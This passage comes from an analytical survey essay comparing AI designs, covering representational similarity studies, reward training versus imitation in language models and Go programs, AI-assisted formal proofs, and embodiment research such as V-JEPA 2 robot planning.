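The second paper, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about improving Mamba. In one experiment, the team disabled groups of internal directions that seemed to hold factual knowledge, then measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. They report that Mamba's perplexity rose by 394.1% while the transformer's stayed comparatively stable, and they interpret this as a sign that Mamba stores facts in a few overlapping places.

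The 394.1% figure is for only one of the nine kinds of fact tested, which broadcaster first aired a programme. The median rise across all nine was 128%. The transformer's predictions improved for seven of the nine, which suggests that the procedure, designed for Mamba, had not found where the transformer stores facts. The experiment also compared only one model of each type, and the two were trained on different text. Mamba may well store facts differently, but this experiment can't show that architecture is the cause.

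### Common and private dimensions in vision models

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, using 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they calculated how similarly it represented every pair of photographs, then broke this pattern of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight, which might be high for animals or for red things. They matched each dimension with its closest counterpart in every other model, subtracted the agreement that shuffled photographs would produce, and averaged the results into a universality score.

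The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the analysis on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions fell well short of a perfect match. The shared dimensions mostly reflected what an object is. People who judged a sample of 1,059 dimensions found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal ones, compared with 4% of the most universal.

To test the effect of architecture, the team compared 64 models trained to classify the same set of images: 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers and 9 models of other types. Architecture had no statistically significant effect on a model's average universality (p = 0.33 after correction for multiple tests). It explained an estimated 7% of the variation, but the margin of error extends to 29%, so a moderate effect remains possible.

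The training task clearly affected universality in a set of 25 networks that had the same architecture and training images. Each had learned a different task, such as recognising objects, judging depth or removing noise from a picture. The type of task explained about 60% of the variation in universality among 23 of them. The other two were left out because each was the only network with its type of task. Networks that had learned to recognise objects and scenes shared the most with other models, and the network that removed noise shared the least. All 25 scored low compared with the full collection, probably because each had such a narrow task.

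These tests compare how much each group shares with models in general, so they do not show whether models of one architecture resemble each other more than they resemble other models. If half of all models were convolutional networks that shared one set of dimensions, and the other half were transformers that shared another, both groups could have the same average score. The finding therefore counts against the idea that one architecture is unusually good at finding common dimensions, but only indirectly against the idea that each architecture has its own set.

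Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, used a different method and found a similar mixture. They broke down the activity of many networks into more than 200,000 dimensions and tested how well the other networks' activity could predict each one. Most dimensions were specific to one network, but a small set appeared in nearly all of them. The pattern held across 19 networks with different architectures trained on the same task, and across nine networks with the same architecture trained on different tasks.

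Most dimensions were also private in 20 networks that shared their architecture, task and data and differed only in their random starting values. A private dimension is therefore not in itself a sign of a different design. To show that two designs produce different representations, researchers have to show that the representations differ more than those of two networks with the same design. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for Pythia.

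The two vision studies disagree somewhat about how much the training task matters, and their choice of tasks may explain this. The task made little visible difference in Chen and Bonner's results, but their nine tasks were object classification and ways of learning general features from unlabelled pictures, such as working out how far an image has been rotated. Mahner and colleagues' 25 tasks included much more specialised ones. Tasks that demand broad knowledge of the visual world may lead networks to learn similar dimensions, while a network that only removes noise can ignore what the picture shows.

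How much the private dimensions matter is harder to settle. Chen and Bonner counted every dimension equally, including those along which a network's activity barely varies, so the private majority they found may consist largely of minor detail. But Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 dimensions per model and found that the private ones, though mostly hard for people to interpret, contributed about as much to a model's pattern of similarities as the shared ones.

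### Shared encoding and shared reasoning

Networks could take in a question the same way and still work out the answer differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for this in 16 language models from eight families, all transformers, using 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main comparisons cover all 91 pairs among 14 of the models.

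Usama and Chang divided each model's layers into two stages at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The researchers conclude that the models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

They also compared untrained models, which had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained models averaged 0.612. On this evidence, training makes networks less alike, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

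Gröger and colleagues' criticism makes both findings look less secure, because Usama and Chang report no shuffled baseline for their CKA scores. Each model represents a problem with more than 1,500 numbers (d), but there were only 800 problems (n). Unrelated random numbers of that width would score at least 0.66 by the formula d/(d + n). Untrained networks are closer to random than trained ones, so much of their 0.864 score may come from width alone. Cárdenas Piepereit ran this check on only one pair of models, and the result also suggests this. The untrained models had a CKA of about 0.8 but a neighbour score of only about 0.05. After training, their CKA was almost zero, while their neighbour score had risen to between 0.18 and 0.30.

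Usama and Chang's own neighbour scores were also higher without training (0.592) than with it (0.435), and chance would give less than 0.01, so width cannot account for them. A more likely cause is that the 800 problems came from four tests, each with its own format and vocabulary. Even an untrained network tends to place texts that share words close together, so mathematics problems end up near each other. Gröger and colleagues note that when inputs fall into groups like this, the shuffling should stay within each group. Nobody appears to have done that here. Until somebody does, the result shows that untrained transformers share a sensitivity to the wording and format of a text, but it does not show that training makes networks' understanding diverge.

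The gap between 0.875 and 0.274 is harder to explain away. The problems and each model's width were the same in both stages, so inflation from width would tend to raise both scores, though perhaps not equally. If the later representations vary mainly along a few directions, they behave like narrower ones and their scores are inflated less. A few units with very large values can also lower CKA, which is how Cárdenas Piepereit explains the low scores of trained models. Usama and Chang did not report the gap in neighbour scores, which would have helped settle this. They also give an average of 0.917 for the models' deep layers, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision.

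Even if the gap is real, different reasoning is only one possible cause. The last layers of a language model prepare its next token. Because the model families use different token vocabularies and begin their answers differently, two models could diverge in those layers even if they had solved a problem by the same steps. The measurements also come from just before the model starts to write, so they miss any reasoning it does as it writes.

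In another of the paper's experiments, a classifier trained to predict from one model's representations whether that model would be right also worked slightly on other models. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The models therefore seem to share some information about their own correctness. But when Usama and Chang removed that information, only 5.5% of answers changed on the problems that most models could solve. A network can represent something without using it much, so two networks can share a representation that has little effect on what either does.

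### Which kinds of difference these methods can detect

Similarity scores come closest to measuring the internal algorithm, one of the three senses of "different in kind", but CKA, nearest neighbours and matched features compare only the representations a system uses, not the steps it takes with them. To compare the steps, researchers have to intervene in a network and observe what changes, as Wang and colleagues did when they traced how Mamba completes a repeated name. Researchers have done this for only a few simple mechanisms. Shared representations make shared steps more likely, but even transformers that learned the same skill, tracking shuffled objects, did it in two different ways.

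Comparing the features that networks learn does not reveal how their abilities differ. Mamba, a recurrent network, and Pythia, a transformer, have closely matching features, even though recurrent networks and transformers differ sharply in copying and recall. Researchers have to test what systems do to compare their abilities or to learn whether they give the same answers and make the same errors.

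None of these studies measured goals. Two networks could represent the world in the same way and still have different goals, as a guard dog and a burglar may both know which window of a house is open but want opposite things to happen there. Researchers could look for features that represent a network's goals and match them across designs, but they would first have to show that those features influence what the network does.

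## Systems that learn from human data and systems that learn from reward

Nearly all the networks compared so far learned from text or pictures made by people. A system can also learn by trial and error, guided only by reward. If how a system learns affects the kind of intelligence it develops, the effect should be easiest to see by comparing a system that learned from human examples with one that never had any.

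### The argument for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitation can make a system competent at much of what people do, but is unlikely on its own to make it surpass them in many important fields. New theorems and technologies are not in existing human data, and developers have nearly used up the data that could still improve a strong system. A system that learns from its own actions keeps producing new data, which improve as the system does.

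Human judgement can also limit a system when people supply the reward. An expert who scores a health assistant's advice by reading it will not reward good advice if they fail to see its value. A reward based on changes in the patient's resting heart rate does not have this limit. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward grounded.

The essay supports distinctness as well as reachability. Silver and Sutton think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for thought, and they expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones, which would also make those systems harder to interpret. They say that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which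 a system that only imitates them cannot do.

Both men now run companies based on this idea. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of Silver's investors, describes a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $5 billion in April 2026. Three of its new hires had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left a company run by the programmer John Carmack in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

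Sutton is wary of simulations too. According to the podcast page for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his co-founder, hold a "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations for as long as it acts. If so, success in a simulated game is limited evidence of what learning from reward can achieve elsewhere.

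### The objection that reward is too sparse

Reward can teach a system only if some of its attempts succeed. In GRPO, the most common algorithm for training language models by reward, the model writes several answers to one problem and a program marks each answer 1 or 0. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

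If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, so it may learn least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

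A system that started from nothing and learned to write from reward alone would almost never get a useful signal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different 20-token answers, and nearly all of them are gibberish. In Go, by contrast, a game between two players who move at random still ends with a winner and a loser. A program that plays itself therefore gets a useful signal from its first game, and its opponent improves at the same rate. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the huge number of possible texts as one reason why reward training for language models starts from a pretrained model.

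*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards are especially rare in fields or styles of reasoning that are new to the model. Many tasks also have no agreed right answer for a program to check, a limit that *SARL* (2026) calls a "bottleneck of verifiability". Transformer observed that in open-ended situations, it can be hard to tell which action led to the reward.

Silver and Sutton answer that an agent acting in the world would have plenty of signals to learn from, such as costs, exam results and energy use. A network could combine these into a reward that fits a user's goal and adjust it as the user gives feedback. They also cite an argument that a single reward might be enough, because even a simple goal can require many skills in a complex environment. Even with plenty to measure, however, an agent with no relevant skill may hardly ever earn the reward. Silver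 and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing agents did not progress from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems, and that this helped turn the field towards human data.

The objection is strongest against systems that learn from reward alone. A system that has already learned to imitate people succeeds often enough to learn from reward. Silver and Sutton accept that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of independent learning.

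### What a self-taught player shares with people

Go is the best-documented case of a task learned both from human data and from reward. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned from human games (MIT Technology Review, *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own*, 2019), then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2017, started with only the rules.

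AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position as input and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to explore 1,600 simulated continuations, and usually chooses a better move than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the result of the game. The improved network then guides a better search, which gives the network a better target. After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

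The two programs also differed in architecture, so the score does not isolate the effect of human data. For a better comparison in the same paper, DeepMind trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves of human experts. This network became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. With architecture held fixed, the learning paradigm changed both how well the program played and how much it played like a person.

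However, learning from human data did not prevent superhuman play. AlphaGo Master used much the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-designed inputs. It beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then came to favor its own variations. It was slow to learn ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. The network therefore ended up with much of the same knowledge as human players, but the same things were not always easy for it to learn.

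In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind examined the overlap more directly in chess. They studied AlphaZero, the successor that learned several board games in the same way. They tested whether a simple formula could read concepts that people use, such as king safety or material balance, from the network's internal numbers. They repeated this for different layers and points in training. Many of the concepts became readable, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

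AlphaZero's openings developed less like human play. AlphaZero began by trying a wide range of first moves and narrowed them down, while recorded human play began with a few favourites and became more varied. Being able to read a concept from the network does not prove that the network uses it, and a search for human concepts cannot find any others.

Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for those others in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025). They searched for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from inferior ones it had considered. A direction counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns from human games did. It also had to be teachable. To test this, the team trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the direction and checked whether that version made better choices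 in new positions.

Four world-class grandmasters then tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new positions. All four did better after the lesson, though with four participants and no control group, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the result suggests that AlphaZero had some knowledge that was missing from human play but that people could learn. It does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is of this kind, because the team discarded every concept that the weaker network could not learn, which may have included some that people could never grasp.

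Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues later found a weakness that ordinary games had hidden in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learns mainly by playing itself. They trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by getting it to overlook the danger to a large ring of its own stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15. Researchers then trained a Go program with a transformer in place of the usual convolutional network, and attackers could still beat it, so the weakness does not seem to come from one architecture. It may come from self-play, in which a program gets little practice at avoiding mistakes that its opponent, a copy of itself, never exploits.

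These game-playing systems are not general. Transformer noted that what AlphaZero learned about chess would not carry over to protein folding, although its learning method might.

### Does reward training add abilities to language models?

Language models learn first from human text and then from reward, and researchers disagree about what the reward training adds. If it only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, the model's abilities still come from imitation.

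The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers collect n attempts at each problem, count the number c that are correct, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all problems

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k with a large k roughly shows which problems a model can solve at all. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

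The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and reward training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. In one experiment, 450 steps of reward training on competition mathematics raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on new problems from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. On 30 questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the original model solved 23 at least once, and a reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model better at finding solutions already within its range but narrowed that range.

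They also tested distillation, in which a smaller model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one. Unlike reward training, this raised the score no matter how many attempts the model was allowed. So in these experiments imitation added abilities and reward did not, the opposite of what Silver and Sutton's argument might suggest. However, the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned from reward, so some of the abilities it passed on may have come from that training.

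Some of the evidence is less decisive than the conclusion. Yue and colleagues report that the original model was already likely to write the trained model's answers, but they analyzed only two problems. On MATH500, an easier test, pass@256 rose slightly after training with each of the six reward algorithms they compared. Lucky guesses could also affect the AIME results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. However, Yue and colleagues checked a sample of solutions by hand and found valid reasoning in most. They also saw the same pattern in coding, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

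In reply, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, with another language model as judge. By this measure, the reward-trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even when many attempts were allowed. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model on a wider range of tasks for more than 2,000 steps, several times as long as in Yue and colleagues' experiment. It learned to solve some puzzles that it had failed on every attempt before this training.

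Another reply, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports an experiment on combining skills. Researchers taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model could then handle longer chains of operations, but a model trained to imitate correct answers to the same problems could not. This is a new ability if combining old skills counts as one.

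Experiments from 2026 mostly find that a model's earlier training determines what reward can achieve. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught models to solve short problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or either way, then rewarded them on longer ones. The models taught only one method improved at first, then stalled at about 50–60% accuracy. The model taught both did better because it learned which method suited which problem. Reward improved the methods the models had already learned, but it did not teach the single-method models the other one.

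*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model answered correctly only after reward training. The model from before this training solved all 29 when it got 64 attempts at each. The paper concludes that short training mainly brings out existing ability, while longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how few of a model's token choices need to change to get most of the benefit of reward training. Reward training had raised the model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model answer the problems again, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the original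 model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% alone. But a few words can redirect a whole line of reasoning, and the answers with inserted tokens were nearly twice as long as the original model's.

Cai and colleagues, by contrast, raised the limit. In each of three rounds, a teacher model wrote solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the student model's ability. The student imitated these solutions and then trained with reward. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of the gain may have come from the teacher, although so few examples could hardly have covered every new problem the students solved.

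Zhang and colleagues still described the question as open in October 2026. The evidence suggests that brief reward training of small models mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It is less informative about the leading models, which are larger and receive far more reward training.

The distinction also matters less as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Judged by single steps, training has only made the model more reliable, but someone who needed the whole task done would see a new ability. Calling it a new ability is more useful for assessing the reachability claim, which concerns what a system can do with a realistic amount of compute.

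### Mathematics as a shared test

Mathematics lets researchers compare designs on problems where a computer can check the answer. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It treats proving a statement as a game. The position is the list of statements still to be proved, a move is one step of reasoning, and the system wins when the list is empty. A network suggests steps, and a search like AlphaZero's explores the promising ones.

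According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through practice. Its network had also learned from human text before that. AlphaProof therefore learned first by imitation and then from a great deal of reward.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. One of the three was the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, though contestants found one of them much easier than the hardest problem. It needed up to three days for a single problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. Silver and Sutton say that it proves theorems "in a manner quite different to human mathematicians", and its uneven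 results are consistent with that.

A year later, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems within the contest's time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary English. Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that produces proofs in Lean, also solved five. All three failed on the same problem, which was also the hardest for the contestants. Six problems are too few to show that the designs have the same strengths, and Aristotle also does some of its planning in ordinary language. But the result gives no sign that working in a formal language leads to different abilities.

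The strongest test of what such systems can discover came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

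No human text contained this proof, so a system that begins by imitating people can help produce knowledge that is not in its data. That refutes the broad claim that imitation-based systems can only repeat or average what people have written. It does not refute Silver and Sutton's narrower claim about imitation "in isolation", because developers also train models like Claude by reward, and Lean supplies the kind of grounded feedback the essay recommends. Alpöge also contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

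The proof weakens the case for discarding human data altogether. If reward training mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, then imitation supplied much of what the proof required and can achieve more than its critics thought. If reward training adds abilities, Silver and Sutton are right about the power of reward, but the system still did not have to learn without human data. Either way, learning without human data is not the only route to superhuman results in mathematics.

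It is harder to judge how alien the reasoning was. Nobody could read the first proof's 17 million lines, but a 76,000-line version followed five days later, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too. The first proof's length is therefore weak evidence that its ideas were unlike those of human mathematicians.

### Can a network invent a concept?

Yuan Cao, who favours neurosymbolic systems, doubts that either kind of training is enough. Transformer quotes him describing an LLM as "a very, very dense net", in which more data and parameters make the mesh finer but holes always remain. He thinks an LLM can only recombine old concepts because its parameters stay fixed after training. He proposes an evolving graph of concepts, based on his account of how people arrived at ideas such as number and entropy.

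Fixed parameters limit a model less than this suggests. A model can write down a new definition and use it for the rest of a task, just as a transformer can track shuffled cups by writing out their order. Silver and Sutton cite a proof that a language model able to add to its own text can, in principle, perform any computation. The model would lose the new concept once the text was gone, but that is a limit on its memory rather than on its ability to invent concepts.

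It is also unclear what would count as inventing a concept. Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy in the 19th century by dividing heat by temperature, two quantities physicists already used. If that was an invention, recombining old concepts can produce a new one, and Cao's distinction needs a more precise definition before anyone can test it.

Training data also makes it hard to test whether a system can arrive at a new concept. The butterfly-wing lattice that Cao's company presented as a success was a poor test, because scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades and some of their papers were probably in an ordinary LLM's training data. A fairer test would be to train both kinds of system only on texts written before a certain concept existed, then see whether either arrived at it. Failure would still be hard to interpret, because there is much less old text than new and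 the system might have had too little to learn from.

Successes in formal mathematics partly support Cao's view. AlphaProof and Aristotle both combine a neural network with Lean, an explicit system of symbols and rules, which makes them neurosymbolic in a broad sense. But Lean's role is to check steps under fixed rules, and neither system has the evolving graph of concepts that Cao thinks is necessary. Models that wrote their olympiad proofs in English also did as well without Lean.

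## Whether a body and senses change the kind of intelligence

Mathematics suits a system without a body better than picking up a cup does, because a proof consists entirely of symbols. People who think embodiment matters make three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that no system can reach general intelligence without a body. The second is that a system with a body needs less data or compute to acquire the same abilities. The third is that a body changes what a system learns, so that systems with and without one would know different things or be good at different tasks.

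If a body is necessary, the reachability claim fails for designs that learn only from text. If a body only makes learning easier, the claim can still hold for those designs, but they would need more resources to learn. The distinctness claim gains support only if a body changes what a system learns. In each case the issue is the body's role in learning. A machine needs an arm to load a dishwasher, but engineers might attach that arm to a system that had already learned nearly everything else from text.

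### The older argument

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case for the importance of a body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that everyday intelligence rests on bodily skills, such as judging how close to stand to a stranger, which nobody can write out as facts and rules. He was criticizing AI built from hand-written rules, so his objection to rules doesn't apply to neural networks, which also acquire skills that nobody wrote down. But such skills might still require a body.

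Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model, and he built robots to demonstrate this. Layers of simple controllers linked their sensors directly to their motors. The lowest layer kept a robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. Brooks noted that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move well than to get from those animals to language and mathematics, and he concluded that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence. Later AI supports this conclusion, since machines now prove famous conjectures but still handle cups clumsily. It also counts against the idea that abstract reasoning can only grow out of bodily skill, because those machines could reason abstractly before they could move skilfully.

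In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens need to move themselves to learn from what they see. They harnessed pairs of kittens to a carousel, so that one walked while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same scene. Afterward, only the kittens that had walked put out their paws to meet an approaching surface and avoided an apparent drop, so acting had changed what they learned from similar sights. The other kittens soon caught up once they could move freely.

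A related theory in psychology, grounded cognition, holds that concepts get their meaning from perception and action. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes it as a reaction against the view that concepts are abstract symbols, much like words in a "language of thought". Besides the body, sources of grounding include a person's situation and regularities in the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity. A system with a camera and no limbs might therefore have some of the grounding that a language model lacks.

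According to *Language writ large*, language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and constraints inherent in human language may explain part of their apparent understanding. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that missing grounding does not automatically disqualify a language model as a model of the mind. Researchers can instead test whether such models do measurably worse on the concepts for which grounding should be important.

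### LeCun's case for predicting summaries

Yann LeCun's current argument starts with the quantity of data. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He usually calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text that trains a large language model.

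The comparison somewhat overstates vision's importance, because one moment's view is nearly identical to the last, whereas text contains knowledge that people have already condensed. People who are blind from birth also become generally intelligent, so sight cannot be necessary, although they still have touch, hearing and movement.

LeCun also argues from planning. In an overview of the field titled *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, 蒋 (2026) quotes him as saying he cannot imagine a true agent that cannot anticipate the consequences of its own actions. In the same article, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. She also says that nobody knows what such a model must contain or whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

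LeCun's proposed method, joint-embedding prediction, differs from next-word prediction mainly in what the network predicts. Given "the cup fell and", a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. This works because the vocabulary is finite and fixed in advance, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A network could generate the frame pixel by pixel, but much of its computation would go to details that it cannot predict and that a robot does not need.

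Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the alternative in detail. A program cuts a video clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 pixels square, and hides some of them. One network, the encoder, turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers that summarise them. A second network, the predictor, receives these summaries and the positions of the hidden blocks, and guesses the summaries of what is hidden. Meanwhile a copy of the encoder sees the whole clip and supplies the target summaries. The loss is the total difference between guess and target:

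loss = ‖ P(E(visible blocks), hidden positions) − E′(whole clip) ‖

Here E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is the copy. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers over the hidden blocks.

Because the network helps to set its own target, the encoder could give every clip the same summary. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, training never adjusts E′ directly. E′ is a running average of the encoder's recent versions, so it changes slowly, and the encoder cannot lower its error by making the target easier to predict.

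The freedom to choose the target also makes the method attractive, because the encoder can leave out whatever it cannot predict. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study of the internals of several video models, which found that training them to predict made them more useful for choosing actions than training them to reconstruct the picture. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, so its architecture is not what sets it apart from a language model.

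### What V-JEPA 2 did on robots

Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. For each frame, this predictor also received the position of the arm's hand, the state of its gripper and the next movement, and learned to predict the encoder's summary of the following frame. The clips were not labelled with the task or with whether the robot had succeeded.

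To act, the system needs a picture of the goal but no reward. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the summary each would lead to, and measures how far each prediction is from the summary of the goal picture. It samples again around the best candidates and repeats this for ten rounds. Then it makes the best movement, observes the result and starts over.

The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, which had learned to imitate more than a million recorded robot movements, and which they trained further on the same dataset that V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came from.

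| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 also did better than Cosmos, a video generator that the team adapted to plan in the same way. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidate movements, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate.

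The system had a lot of help in achieving these results. For pick-and-place, it received two intermediate pictures, one showing the robot holding the object and the other showing the object near its destination. That may be why it succeeded more often at placing the cup than at the separate task of just grasping it. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the system has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move.

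A million hours is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and the four-year-old can do far more with a cup, so the 62 hours don't show that sensory learning needs little data. Triggs (2026) similarly argues in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?* that the method is promising because it predicts something different, but that it still needs plenty of data.

V-JEPA 2 also does not test whether a body reduces the data or compute needed for learning. A test would have to compare a system that learns from its own actions with one that learns only from observation, using equal data and compute. People steered the arm in V-JEPA 2's robot videos, so the model learned only from observation and not from its own successes and failures.

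V-JEPA 2's test results do show that different data lead to different strengths. Its billion-parameter encoder scored 75.3% on recognising actions from motion, such as pushing an object from left to right, while the best of three encoders trained on still images scored 55.4%. V-JEPA 2 did worse at recognising objects in photographs, scoring 84.6% against 86.1% to 88.0% for the others. The encoders learned from different datasets by different methods, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from training on video.

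### Meta and AMI Labs in late 2026

Meta continued this line of work after LeCun left. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, again on top of a frozen video encoder. Prediction error fell smoothly as compute increased, and a curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the error of the larger ones.

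Abilities appeared in a consistent order. In simulation, models could move the arm to a target after about 10^20 FLOPs of training and move it while holding something after about 3 × 10^20. Getting around an obstacle took about 10^21, and pushing an object towards a target took about 10^22. The last is less than a tenth of GPT-3's training compute, so by this measure simple physical skills take little compute to learn.

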